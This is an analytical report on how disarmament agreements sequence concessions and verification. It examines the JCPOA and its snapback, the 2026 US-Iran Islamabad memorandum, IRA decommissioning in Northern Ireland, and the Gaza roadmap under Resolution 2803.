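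The defenders also pointed to snapback, which for ten years meant that the limits would not simply expire while Iran cheated. Snapback ended on Termination Day, in October 2025, more than five years before the limits on enrichment levels and stockpiles. For those last years, restoring UN sanctions would again have needed a vote that Russia or China could veto.

The deal broke down in its third year, well before the centrifuge cap or the stockpile limit was due to expire, so the nuclear sunsets were never tested.

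### The American withdrawal and Iran's reply

On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal. He objected to its sunsets and its lack of limits on Iran's missiles and regional conduct. The IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Iran had twice slightly exceeded its heavy-water limit in 2016 and corrected the excess each time. Nephew described the withdrawal as a violation of the agreement "in the absence of Iranian material breach".

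Trump restored the American sanctions in August and November 2018 on his own authority, without needing snapback, and threatened to penalize foreign companies that kept trading with Iran. The UN and EU sanctions remained lifted, but European firms left Iran rather than lose the American market. By late 2019 Iran's oil exports had fallen from about 2.5 million barrels a day to a few hundred thousand. Iran had lost most of what it gained from the deal, and the United States faced no penalty under it.

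Iran kept to the limits for another year, hoping that Europe would make up for the lost sanctions relief. In May 2019 it announced that it would stop observing some of them, and from July it exceeded them in stages, initially about 60 days apart. It cited the clauses that allowed it to stop meeting some of its commitments, and said it would reverse the steps if relief returned.

| Date | Iran's step |
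|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the 300 kg stockpile limit, then the 3.67% enrichment limit |
| September 2019 | Dropped limits on centrifuge research |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow |
| January 2020 | Said it would observe no limit on centrifuge numbers |
| January 2021 | Resumed enrichment to 20% |
| February 2021 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol |
| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60% |

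The early steps resembled the small, graduated penalties that Schelling thought most credible, this time imposed by Iran. They put pressure on Europe while leaving Iran room to return to compliance. The later steps did more lasting damage. Iran could dilute its uranium again, but its engineers would still know how to run advanced centrifuges, and inspectors could not fully reconstruct what had happened while they were shut out of the workshops.

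Britain, France and Germany opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website on the Council's practice, noted reports that they were trying to save the deal, though this step could eventually lead to snapback. The three countries did not take the matter to the Council.

In August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal, the United States invoked the procedure in Resolution 2231 for restoring UN sanctions. It argued, in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), that the resolution named it as a participant and that leaving a non-binding political arrangement could not change a binding resolution. The argument had some basis in the text, but thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected it, mostly because they thought a state that had left the deal could not use its remedies. The United States declared the UN sanctions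 restored in September, but almost every other government ignored the declaration. President Joe Biden withdrew the claim in February 2021.

### Who should return first

Biden and Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, both wanted to revive the deal, but each government thought the other had to move first. Biden said in February 2021 that he would not lift sanctions to bring Iran back to the table, and that Iran had to stop exceeding the enrichment limits. Khamenei said that the United States had to lift all its sanctions in practice, not just on paper, and that Iran would return after verifying this.

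Iran and the United States each had a case. The United States had broken its commitments first, so Iran saw no reason to make concessions twice for relief it had already earned. The Americans answered that Iran's breaches were growing more dangerous by the month, and that if they lifted sanctions first, they would have no leverage left to get the centrifuges switched off.

Talks on returning to the deal began in Vienna in April 2021, with European diplomats carrying messages because Iran refused to meet the Americans directly. Working groups listed the sanctions to lift and the nuclear steps to reverse, and another worked on the order. By February 2022 a draft split the return into smaller trades, made in phases, which largely avoided the question of who would go first. Iran would begin by suspending enrichment above 5%, and diplomats expected it to recover about $7 billion held in South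 Korea at that stage. The main sanctions would end only after both sides had confirmed the first steps.

In the talks on restoring the deal, Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave it, as Trump had in 2018. Biden could not give one, since even a treaty approved by the Senate would probably not have stopped a determined successor. Iran also wanted the IAEA to drop an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, and for a time it wanted the United States to take the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, off a terrorism list. In August 2022 the United States renewed some waivers for civilian nuclear projects in Iran (United Nations, 2022), but it kept the main sanctions. The talks stalled the next month.

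By October 2023, hardly any party was still carrying out the original deal. The UN missile limits expired on schedule that month, on Transition Day, but Britain and the EU cited Iran's breaches and kept sanctions they had promised to lift. Iran called this another failure to honor the deal.

### The European trigger of August 2025

Britain, France and Germany could use snapback only until 18 October 2025, and the Council needed 30 days to act on a notification, so the three governments had to decide by about mid-September. Inspectors lost access to the main enrichment sites after the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025. By then, Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than 40 times the agreed limit. The three governments offered to postpone the deadline if Iran restored access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. They reached no agreement on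 those terms and notified the Council on 28 August.

The procedure then worked as designed. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief. Only Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria supported it, leaving it five votes short of the nine it needed, so nobody had to use a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, until 18 April 2026, to give diplomacy more time. Their draft, summarized in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025), welcomed a recent agreement between Iran and the IAEA on inspections. It also got four votes. The six old resolutions took effect again at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September, three weeks before they would have expired permanently.

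The Europeans acted when they did partly because their power to restore sanctions through snapback was about to expire. With a later expiry date, they could have kept that power while they waited to see whether the inspection agreement worked.

Russia, China and Iran say that none of this had legal effect. They argue that snapback has to start with a complaint through the JCPOA's dispute process, according to a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated. The Europeans point out that they opened that process in 2020 and never resolved the dispute. Russia, China and Iran also argue that a party in default cannot punish another party's default. Iran's envoy, quoted in the Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC*, said that the three European governments had failed to meet their own obligations and so had no standing.

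The Europeans have the better reading of the resolution. It requires only a notification from a participant that believes there is significant non-performance, and "encourages" the parties to use the dispute process first. The JCPOA asks the complainant to describe its efforts to exhaust that process, but not to prove that it has kept all its own commitments. Iran's complaint is fairer as a criticism of the design, because the United States had broken the deal first and left, and the remedy could be used only against Iran.

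Resolution 2231 named nobody to rule on whether a notification was valid, so each government has decided for itself. Russia and China hold that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025, ending the Security Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue. The Western powers say it did not expire, because its terms cancel the expiry if the old sanctions have returned.

The dispute has left the UN with little means of monitoring the restored sanctions. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return, but they can obstruct the bodies that monitor them. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reported on 10 September 2026 that the two were resisting a Western attempt to revive the committee, which had no chair and could not work. A week later they vetoed an American draft resolution, which had 11 votes in favour, to extend the mandate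 of the committee's panel of experts (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). They had already rejected all eight experts whom the UN Secretariat proposed in April. Britain's ambassador said that the sanctions remained binding on every member state, while Russia's envoy said that they had never come back (Mehr News Agency, *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*, for the envoy's statement).

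## Iran in 2026: sanctions waivers before inspections

In June 2026 the United States let Iran sell its oil, although inspectors had not returned to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States had bombed a year earlier. By then the United States and Iran were also trying to end a war. They had been negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, and the price of a barrel reached $125 in late April. Pakistan arranged a ceasefire on 8 April, but talks in Islamabad failed within days and the US Navy blockaded Iran's ports.

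According to The National's *Why Iran's limited economic relief was easy come, easy go* (2026), no Iranian tanker got through the blockade, and Iran's exports fell 78% between April and May. Each side could now offer the other something valuable unrelated to uranium.

### What the memorandum exchanged

The result was the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding, a 14-point framework. NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) reproduces it from a leaked copy. The parties had 60 days, extendable by mutual consent, to negotiate a final deal. Some of the relief was due before those negotiations began, and the rest depended on their outcome.

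| American step | When it was due | Iranian step linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the naval blockade | Begin at signature, finish within 30 days | Restore shipping through the strait |
| Waive sanctions on oil exports | At signature | None named |
| Release frozen funds | On implementation, by procedures still to be agreed | None named |
| Agree on a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion | Details in the final deal | Conclude the final deal |
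| End all sanctions | On a schedule in the final deal | Dispose of enriched uranium on the same schedule |
| Withdraw forces from Iran's vicinity | Within 30 days after the final deal | Conclude the final deal |

The blockade clause came closest to a step-for-step exchange. While the US Navy withdrew, it would let traffic through in proportion to the traffic Iran restored in the strait. Anyone with ship-tracking data could check this, so the parties hardly needed a certifier.

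The nuclear clauses were much looser. Iran reaffirmed that it would not procure or develop nuclear weapons. It agreed to dispose of its enriched uranium by a method still to be settled, which would at minimum involve diluting it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. The parties would discuss enrichment later, and until then Iran would maintain the "status quo" of its nuclear programme. Nobody could determine what that status quo was without inspectors at the bombed sites.

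Under paragraph 13 of the memorandum, negotiations on the remaining subjects, including uranium, would start only after the parties had begun to carry out the clauses on the ceasefire, the blockade, shipping, oil waivers and frozen funds. The United States therefore had to let Iran sell oil before Iran would negotiate about its uranium, whereas Iraq could not sell oil freely until it had finished disarming.

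The relief at this stage suspended sanctions rather than terminating them, and the memorandum had no procedure for deciding whether a party had defaulted. Paragraph 12 left monitoring to an "executive mechanism" that did not exist yet. The United States also promised to end the UN sanctions, but it could not do so alone, and Russia and China said those sanctions were no longer in force.

Two published copies of the memorandum differ in a full stop that affects when the United States must make Iran's frozen funds available. In NPR's copy, it undertakes to do so "upon the implementation of this MoU". Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) has a full stop before those words, so that only an agreement on procedures is due at implementation. Iran claimed that it would get billions of dollars immediately, and the Trump administration denied it. An American official had read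 the terms aloud to reporters, but the law firm Baker McKenzie's *OFAC Begins to Relax US Sanctions to Implement US-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) notes that no US agency had formally published them.

The reported dates differ because some refer to the agreement, some to the planned signing ceremony and some to the actual signing. *US releases official agreement with Iran. Read the 14-point text* (Treene, Liptak and Salem, 2026) dates the agreement to the weekend of 13–14 June. On 14 June a senior Iranian official described a final draft to Reuters (*Iran says draft US deal includes oil sanctions waiver, nuclear limits*, 2026). The official signing was planned for 19 June in Switzerland, according to Raufoglu (*US Officials Disclose Details Of Framework Deal With Iran*). Instead, President Trump, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, and Pakistan's prime minister signed remotely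 on 17 June. Technical talks opened in Switzerland on 21 June.

### What officials had promised on 12 June

Five days before the signing, a senior American official told reporters that Iran would get nothing for signing or negotiating, and would earn relief by carrying out its obligations. IANS's *Iran gets no sanctions relief until it complies* (2026) quotes the official as saying, "If they turn over the nuclear material as promised, they'll get something." The official said that dismantling nuclear facilities would earn Iran "something else", and that verification would determine when it received each benefit.

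On 22 June the Treasury issued a licence for the production, delivery and sale of Iranian oil and petrochemicals, valid until 21 August (OFAC's *Issuance of Iran-related General License* (2026)). Iran had not surrendered or diluted any uranium under the deal, and nobody had certified a nuclear step. The official had also said the agreement would require Iran to dismantle key facilities and send its enriched material abroad, but the memorandum requires neither. The briefing is much closer to the final deal Washington wanted than to the one Trump signed.

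Al-Monitor's *US authorizes Iranian oil sales* (2026) quotes a post in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent justified the licence by saying that Iran had committed to free transit through the strait and to letting IAEA inspectors into the country. But these were promises, and the briefing had made relief depend on performance. The licence was also less generous than the memorandum because it lasted 60 days, while the memorandum's waivers were to continue until sanctions ended.

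Although Bessent mentioned inspectors, the licence was mainly part of the bargain over the war. Paragraph 13 grouped oil waivers with the ceasefire and the reopening of the strait, and the United States later revoked the licence over attacks on ships, not over anything Iran had done with its uranium. The parties reserved the permanent end of sanctions for nuclear steps but never agreed on a schedule for it. The IAEA had no part in releasing the oil money, whereas the interim deal of 2013 had tied each payment to an IAEA report.

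### Rebuilding the baseline

Inspectors would have had a lot of work to do before they could certify anything, mainly on the 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which they had been unable to verify since June 2025. Davenport (2026), in *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*, thinks most of it is probably intact but inaccessible in underground stores that the strikes had blocked.

A new baseline would have to start with an Iranian declaration of what survived and where it was. Inspectors would then need to be present as workers dug out the containers, to weigh and sample the contents and compare the results with their records from before the strikes. They would also have to account for centrifuges and their parts, which are easier to move and hide, and for which the inspectors' records already had gaps from 2021 onwards.

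Inspectors might never account for all of Iran's uranium. Any missing material could be under rubble, or Iran could have moved it, and inspectors couldn't tell which from the outside. They faced a similar problem in Iraq, which destroyed its weapons in 1991 without documenting it. By the IAEA's measure, about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% could yield one bomb after further enrichment, so a discrepancy of even a tenth of the stockpile would be roughly one bomb's worth.

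Davenport recommends excavating the uranium under IAEA supervision and diluting it to below 5%. That would take roughly 13 kg of natural uranium for every kilogram of uranium enriched to 60%, and Iran could reverse the dilution only by enriching again. Iran could then sell the diluted uranium, send it to an international fuel bank in Kazakhstan or store it above ground under constant monitoring. Davenport also wants inspectors back at all the nuclear sites as soon as possible, with deadlines for Iran to answer their requests. She thinks Iran is more likely to accept deadlines than a demand for access "anywhere, anytime", which no state is likely to grant in full.

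Excavation would be slow, but Iran could have admitted inspectors within days, so access was the obvious nuclear step to trade for the first oil licence. Bessent's announcement suggested that the two governments had made that trade, but Enerdata's *US authorises 60-day waiver enabling Iranian crude oil exports* (2026) reports that Iranian officials denied making any new commitment on inspections. The dispute was still going on on 25 June. In *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verifying Uranium Stocks*, former officials told Furlong that success would depend on how much access inspectors got, and that the work would be a "heavy slog" after such a long gap.

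The memorandum supports Iran to the extent that it provides for the IAEA to supervise dilution under the final deal but does not require Iran to readmit inspectors before then. If Iran did agree to readmit them earlier, the commitment was apparently oral or unpublished, since Bessent linked it to the talks in Switzerland. The United States had relied on a partly oral assurance about inspections once before, when it took North Korea off the terrorism list in 2008. Iran's position was weaker on whether it had to admit inspectors at all, because its existing safeguards agreement with the IAEA already obliged it to do so.

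### The licence lasts fifteen days

In early July Iran's Revolutionary Guards attacked three tankers in the strait. CBS News' *U.S. rescinds waiver permitting Iranian oil sales after Iran attacks tankers* reported that on 7 July the Treasury revoked the licence and American forces struck targets in Iran. Companies had until 17 July to complete sales already in progress, but the proceeds had to go into a blocked account. Iran rushed at least 10 million barrels of oil out to sea. Trump declared the ceasefire over but agreed to continue talks. Fighting resumed on 8 July.

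Each government accused the other of breaking the memorandum. An American official said the deal was "entirely performance-based" and that Iran would benefit only if it behaved well. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, called the revocation a breach. He could point to paragraph 10, which promised waivers until the end of sanctions and made no exception for noncompliance. But Iran had undertaken to use its "best efforts" to give commercial ships safe passage, and attacking tankers is hard to reconcile with that. The parties had not set up their monitoring mechanism before they signed, so no agreed body could hear either complaint.

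The memorandum also did not settle how the strait would be run. Iran was to discuss its future administration with Oman, and has since insisted that ships use a route it designates and coordinate their passage with its armed forces. The United States treats this as an attempt to close an international waterway. The deal therefore failed over an ambiguity about shipping, less than three weeks after the signing and before the two sides had exchanged anything for a nuclear step. Its failure is little evidence of whether Iran would have admitted inspectors in return for oil sales.

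### Whether the United States should have moved first

Nikki Haley, Trump's former ambassador to the United Nations, objected as soon as the terms became public. "There should be zero sanctions relief day one," she wrote in a post quoted by CBS News' *Here's how Trump's memo of understanding with Iran compares*. She argued that Iran would profit from oil before it had given anything up. The official who briefed reporters on 12 June had defended the deal on the same principle.

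After the text came out, an official defended it differently, describing a "dial" in International Business Times Australia's *US Releases 14-Point Memorandum of Understanding with Iran on Nuclear Issues*. The agreement would immediately open the strait and commit Iran to destroying its enriched uranium, and the United States would then increase relief as Iran's behaviour improved. Washington was also in a hurry. On 17 June Trump said oil reserves would run out in about four weeks. He was much less worried about the 60% enriched uranium, because he believed nobody could get at it under the rubble "for a long time".

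Iran had its own reasons to want sanctions relief before inspections. The United States had left the 2015 deal while Iran was complying with it, and had attacked Iran in February during talks. According to The Washington Times (2026), the oil licence met a major demand that Tehran had made before negotiations. Davenport, who supported the memorandum, argued that an agreement would discourage Iran from building a bomb only if it gave Iran clear benefits.

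Events in July answer part of Haley's objection. The United States withdrew the oil licence within a day of deciding to, after Iran had sold oil under it for only fifteen days. But relief that is so easy to withdraw is worth less to the recipient. Alex Zerden, a former Treasury official, questioned the value of such licences if conditions can change so abruptly, and contrasted Iran's case with the methodical lifting of sanctions on Syria. Farhad Alavi, a sanctions lawyer, expected the unpredictability to keep many buyers away. The next waiver would therefore have to be longer or larger to tempt Iran as much as the first.

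A better criticism is that the memorandum tied the nuclear talks too closely to the dispute over shipping. Paragraph 13 made the talks depend on continued implementation of the oil and shipping clauses, so one attack in the strait could also stop discussion of uranium. The United States could have ended its blockade in exchange for open shipping and withheld the oil licence until inspectors arrived. Iran might have refused, but the United States would not yet have granted any sanctions relief.

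### The drafts of autumn 2026

Mediators kept trying, and in early August Qatar said a draft on reopening the strait was circulating. But by late August Trump had lost interest in the original terms and preferred economic pressure, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). The United States again blockaded Iranian ports and began escorting tankers through the strait.

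On 25 October Qatari mediators gave Iran a new draft. Reuters' *Qatari mediators present Iran with new deal to end the war* (2026) cites an official briefed on the negotiations, who said the draft set out seven days of confidence-building steps, with each side required to act daily. A week later Iran's negotiators left Doha while a draft circulated, according to an official quoted in Reuters' *Iranians have left Doha talks, draft proposal for US deal being circulated* (2026), who said they had not left because of any difficulty but gave no details of the draft's terms.

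Reuters' accounts support only the existence of a draft and its seven-day timetable. Other claims about the draft are unconfirmed. Sputnik's *US Approves Draft Agreement With Iran Presented by Qatari Mediators* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, relays a pan-Arab newspaper's report that Washington had accepted it. A week later Al Arabiya, also citing unnamed sources, described a plan from Qatar and Pakistan. According to the summary in 1news.az's *Media*, the United States had agreed to let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67%, the limit in the 2015 deal, and was considering the release of $6–9 billion, while the parties were still discussing the return of inspectors and whether a third country should take the highly enriched uranium. If the report is accurate, Washington had conceded a lot, since in June Trump wanted Iran to suspend all enrichment for 15 to 20 years.

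Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has publicly described a shorter timetable. *Иран каза кога ще отвори Ормузкия проток*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, traces it to a seven-day plan that Iran sent through Qatar in September, under which the United States would act first. Mediators then suggested cutting the plan to two days. The United States would meet its commitments on the first day, and Iran would open the Strait of Hormuz and begin talks on a final deal on the second. Araghchi said on 20 November that two hours might be enough.

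A shorter interval reduces the risk of going first. If the United States lifted its blockade and Iran failed to open the strait two hours later, the navy could resume the blockade almost immediately. Money that Iran had already moved out of a frozen account, or uranium that it had handed over, could not be recovered as quickly, and both governments are asking for steps of this kind. According to VOV's *Qatar tiếp tục nỗ lực khôi phục hòa đàm Mỹ* (2026), a Vietnamese report of 1 December, Iran wants the fighting stopped on all fronts, its assets released and sanctions lifted before it acts. The United States wants the strait open and all the highly enriched uranium surrendered first.

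Washington has not publicly accepted the two-day plan. In late November, Araghchi said the offer still stood but there was nothing new to report. Trump said he doubted Iran would make a deal. In the week to 18 November, shipping through the strait was about 65% below its prewar level. On 1 December, a Qatari official said the parties were still exchanging messages.

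## Northern Ireland and Gaza: troop withdrawal and the disarming of armed groups

The Northern Ireland and Gaza agreements are peace settlements with armed groups, not treaties between states. This report includes them because negotiators tied troop withdrawal directly to the surrender of weapons. Armed groups are in some ways harder to disarm than governments because they rarely have an official list of their weapons, and members who dislike a deal can leave with their guns.

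### Northern Ireland: weapons before talks

The Irish Republican Army (IRA) had fought since about 1970 to end British rule in Northern Ireland and unite it with the rest of Ireland. Loyalist groups fought to keep it British, and roughly 3,500 people died in the conflict. The IRA declared a ceasefire in August 1994, and the loyalists followed in October. Sinn Féin, the IRA's political ally, expected to join talks on Northern Ireland's future.

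In March 1995 Sir Patrick Mayhew, the British minister for Northern Ireland, set three conditions for Sinn Féin to join the talks. The IRA had to accept disarmament in principle, agree on a method, and give up some weapons. The third condition meant that the IRA had to start disarming before Sinn Féin could join, although Britain asked for only a token quantity. Unionists, who wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, did not want to negotiate with a party whose ally could resume bombing if the talks went badly. Republicans replied that Britain had added the demand after the ceasefire and wanted a surrender from an army it had not defeated.

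The British and Irish governments asked George Mitchell, a former US senator, to lead an international inquiry into disarming the armed groups. The Mitchell report of January 1996 concluded that the groups would not give up any weapons before all-party talks, and proposed that they give up some during the talks. To enter the talks, a party would have to commit to six principles, including exclusively peaceful methods and total disarmament verifiable by an independent commission. The report also recommended that disarmament suggest neither victory nor defeat, that surrendered weapons not be used as evidence in court, and that groups be allowed to destroy their own weapons.

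The prime minister, John Major, accepted the report but proposed an election to choose the negotiators, which republicans saw as another delay. On 9 February 1996 the IRA ended its ceasefire with a lorry bomb in London's Docklands that killed two people. The IRA had apparently begun preparing the attack before the report came out, so Major's response is unlikely to have caused it. The long wait for talks is a more plausible cause. Talks opened in June without Sinn Féin.

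Tony Blair's government took office in May 1997 and dropped the demand that the IRA give up weapons before talks. The IRA renewed its ceasefire in July, and Sinn Féin joined the talks in September after accepting the Mitchell principles. Two unionist parties walked out. The IRA gave up no weapons during the talks, so the parallel disarmament that Mitchell had proposed never took place.

### Weapons before government

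The Good Friday Agreement of 10 April 1998 created a power-sharing government of unionists and nationalists. The parties promised to "use any influence they may have" to get all paramilitary groups to disarm within two years of the referendums on the agreement, by 22 May 2000. The IRA did not sign the agreement. Britain promised to return to normal security arrangements as early as it could, "consistent with the level of threat", but gave no troop numbers or dates. The agreement set a firmer timetable for releasing prisoners. Those whose organizations kept their ceasefires would be free within two years, whether or not anyone had disarmed, and more than 400 had left prison by the summer of 2000.

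David Trimble, who led the largest unionist party, refused to form a government with Sinn Féin until the IRA began to disarm. His party's slogan was "no guns, no government". Sinn Féin answered that the agreement did not make disarmament a condition of office, and that the party had won its ministries in an election. Sinn Féin was right about the text, but the agreement's two-year target for *complete* disarmament implied an early start, and Blair had assured Trimble in a letter that he thought disarmament should begin straight away.

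The dispute delayed the government by about a year and a half. After another review by Mitchell, Trimble agreed to enter government before the IRA disarmed, and ministers took office on 2 December 1999. He gave a party official a post-dated letter of resignation to use if disarmament did not follow. The IRA appointed a representative to talk to the disarmament commission but gave up no weapons. On 11 February 2000, Britain suspended the government, and the IRA withdrew its representative.

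An intermediate step allowed the process to resume. In May the IRA said that it would put its arms "completely and verifiably" beyond use, but did not say when. In the meantime, it would let two outsiders inspect some of its arms dumps and return to check that nobody had used the weapons. The inspectors were Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, who had helped negotiate the end of apartheid in South Africa. The two governments moved the target date for disarmament to June 2001, and the ministers returned to office. The inspections gave unionists some assurance while leaving the IRA with its weapons, much as the freeze at Yongbyon had left North Korea with its spent fuel.

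The June deadline also passed without disarmament, and Trimble resigned in July 2001. In August police in Colombia arrested three Irish republicans on suspicion of training guerrillas, which embarrassed Sinn Féin's supporters in the United States. The attacks of 11 September then made Americans much less tolerant of armed groups. On 23 October the commission announced that it had watched the IRA put some arms beyond use for the first time. The next day Britain said it would demolish several army posts and watchtowers. It is hard to say which of the pressures on the IRA mattered most, but they came when Sinn Féin held ministries that it could lose.

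### The troop timetable

Britain set firm dates for its troop reductions only when the IRA was close to finishing disarmament. On 28 July 2005 the IRA ordered an end to its armed campaign. Four days later the British government published a two-year programme to cut the garrison from about 10,500 troops to no more than 5,000, close bases and disband the locally recruited battalions that served only in Northern Ireland. The disarmament commission did not certify that the IRA had disarmed until 26 September, eight weeks after the programme was published.

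The programme depended on continued peace, but Britain did not tie parts of it to specific quantities of weapons. A separate body, the Independent Monitoring Commission, reported on whether Britain was keeping to it. The army's operation in Northern Ireland ended on 31 July 2007, after 38 years, but the two main loyalist groups did not disarm until 2009 and 2010. So Britain had tied its withdrawal to the overall threat, and mainly to the IRA, rather than to every group's disarmament.

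Britain had published the dates for its troop withdrawal and an outside body was checking whether it met them, which gave the IRA fairly good protection against default. Britain took little risk because Northern Ireland was still part of the United Kingdom, so troops could come back without crossing a border or asking anyone's permission.

### A commission that kept its inventory secret

The Independent International Commission on Decommissioning certified the disarmament. The British and Irish governments set it up in 1997 under John de Chastelain, a Canadian general who had served on Mitchell's inquiry. Its members went to secret locations, watched the IRA put weapons beyond use and recorded what they saw. They published no inventory, photographs or description of the method. At the final stage in 2005, a Catholic priest, Alec Reid, and a Methodist minister, Harold Good, also watched and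 later vouched for what they had seen.

Secrecy made it easier for the IRA to disarm without appearing to surrender, and it reduced the legal risk to the people who brought the weapons. The demand for public proof had already caused one deal to fail in late 2004. Ian Paisley, whose Democratic Unionist Party had overtaken Trimble's, wanted photographs of the disarmament and said that the IRA needed to be humiliated. The governments suggested taking photographs and publishing them once a new government was in place, but the IRA refused.

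But secrecy made the commission's findings less useful as a signal for the other side to act. In October 2003 the governments, Sinn Féin, the IRA and Trimble had arranged a sequence of statements and actions for a single day. The IRA carried out its third act of disarmament, and de Chastelain confirmed it. The parties had not agreed beforehand how much he would have to disclose, and because the IRA had insisted on confidentiality, he could describe the weapons only in general terms. Trimble said this was not enough to persuade unionists and halted the sequence before taking his own step.

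The commission could establish that particular weapons were out of use, but it had a much weaker basis for saying that the IRA had no others. The IRA had never made a public baseline declaration. The commission compared its list with British and Irish intelligence estimates, found the two consistent, and relied on the IRA's assurance that nothing remained. The comparison would not have revealed a cache that was missing from the estimates.

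Early in 2006 the Independent Monitoring Commission said it had received reports that the IRA had kept some weapons. The disarmament commission consulted the Irish police and stood by its finding that the IRA had disarmed. In 2015 a British government assessment concluded that the IRA still had access to some weapons. By then the IRA had kept the peace for ten years, so the certification had been good enough for the settlement, even though disarmament was probably incomplete. Outsiders still cannot check the finding, because the disarmament commission left its records with the US State Department instead of publishing them when it closed in 2011.

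### What the Gaza clause requires

The Gaza plan of September 2025 links troop withdrawal to disarmament much more explicitly. According to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2803* (2025), the Council endorsed the plan in November by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. Under paragraph 7 of the resolution, the Israeli army will withdraw "based on standards, milestones, and timeframes linked to demilitarization", as the international stabilization force "establishes control and stability".

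The word "linked" does not specify the order of withdrawal and disarmament. Israel could withdraw from a district after each group of tunnels is destroyed, or wait until disarmament is complete, and describe either approach as linked. The annex supports the step-by-step reading because it says the army will hand over territory "progressively". But it also freezes the battle lines "until conditions are met for the complete staged withdrawal", which could mean that the conditions must be met before any withdrawal begins.

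The Israeli army and the guarantors (Egypt, Qatar, Türkiye and the United States) help to set the milestones. Hamas has no formal role in setting them, although they concern its weapons. The resolution authorizes the stabilization force and the Board of Peace, the transitional administration that President Trump chairs, only until 31 December 2027 unless the UN Security Council decides otherwise.

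The Board of Peace's *Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2026), its first report to the Council, counts about 350 km of tunnels to neutralize. Nickolay Mladenov, the board's high representative for Gaza, said in August that destroying them would take more than a decade at the current rate, according to JNS's *Mladenov* (2026). He hoped that contractors with more machinery could speed up the work. If full withdrawal has to wait until every tunnel is destroyed, the force that is supposed to take over the territory could lose its authorization before then.

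Israel and Hamas completed the exchange of hostages and prisoners, for which each side had a definite list. Hamas returned the last living hostages on 13 October 2025. Israel released the prisoners it had promised and recovered the last hostage's body on 26 January 2026. Hamas then had no hostages left to bargain with, and its weapons became its main leverage.

### A certifier for the milestones

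In May 2026 Mladenov proposed a 15-point roadmap for the rest of the plan. He told the Security Council that "each step by one side triggers a step by the other" and that an independent committee would confirm every step (quoted in Arab Center Washington DC, *Can the Board of Peace's Gaza Roadmap Survive the Disarmament Deadlock?*). Hamas and other factions accepted a version of the roadmap on 30 July.

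The roadmap (reproduced in Center for Israel Education, 2026) fills the gap that the resolution left over certification. An International Verification Committee would certify that both parties had met their commitments before the next phase began. Its members would represent the guarantors, the Board of Peace and the stabilization force. Neither Israel nor Hamas would have a seat, so neither could certify its own compliance. The United States would have unusually large influence because it is a guarantor, its president chairs the board and an American general commands the force. The roadmap does not specify whether the committee needs a majority or unanimity to certify a step.

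The roadmap requires several steps before any disarmament. Israel must fulfill its commitments under the October 2025 ceasefire protocol, particularly ending military operations, and the factions must also stop fighting. A committee of Palestinian administrators, the National Committee for the Administration of Gaza, then enters the territory, and the stabilization force deploys. The committee begins to collect heavy weapons and deal with depots, weapons factories and tunnels only after these steps, and this work is "linked to an Israeli withdrawal, in phases". Personal weapons come under Palestinian licensing law. Palestinians keep the weapons, and nobody may transfer them to Israel.

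The milestones have not yet been set. The parties are to draw up the timetable within 14 days after everyone approves the roadmap, and the verification committee can extend that period. The roadmap does not require Hamas to declare how many rockets or rifles it has. JNS's *Board of Peace briefs Trump on latest Gaza developments, Kushner says* (2026) quotes Mladenov as writing on 30 November that no party could credibly claim "that compliance cannot be measured". Inspectors could measure some kinds of compliance, such as whether the strikes had stopped or the administrators had arrived. But without a baseline count, they could not measure what proportion of its weapons Hamas had surrendered, and they would have no agreed schedule of withdrawals to match against that proportion.

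### Who goes first in Gaza

Within days of the announcement, the parties were describing different agreements.

| Source of the position | What has to happen first |
|---|---|
| Roadmap text | Israel and the factions stop fighting; administrators and the stabilization force arrive; disarmament and withdrawal then proceed in linked phases |
| Hamas | Israel ends its attacks and pulls back at least to the line agreed in October 2025 |
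| Israel | Hamas gives up all its weapons, including light ones, before any withdrawal |
| Board of Peace, from August | Hamas gives up all its weapons and tunnels before Israel withdraws beyond the October 2025 line |

That line, the "yellow line", would leave Israel with about 53% of Gaza. By the summer of 2026 Israel held roughly 64%, according to The American Conservative's *The Board of Peace's New Gaza Deal Faces Major Hurdles*. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas negotiator, said Hamas would take no step towards disarmament until Israel withdrew to the line. Hamas also set broader conditions for discussing its heavy weapons, including a complete Israeli withdrawal and progress towards a Palestinian state.

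The board had presented the roadmap as a step-for-step exchange, but on 3 August it adopted a sequence close to Israel's. After a meeting with Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, the board said Hamas had assured the mediators that withdrawal would begin only after Hamas had given up its light weapons, heavy weapons and tunnels. The Media Line's *Board of Peace Backs Hamas Disarmament-First Gaza Framework* reports the statement. The roadmap's text contains no such assurance, and the board's account contradicts what Hamas was telling reporters.

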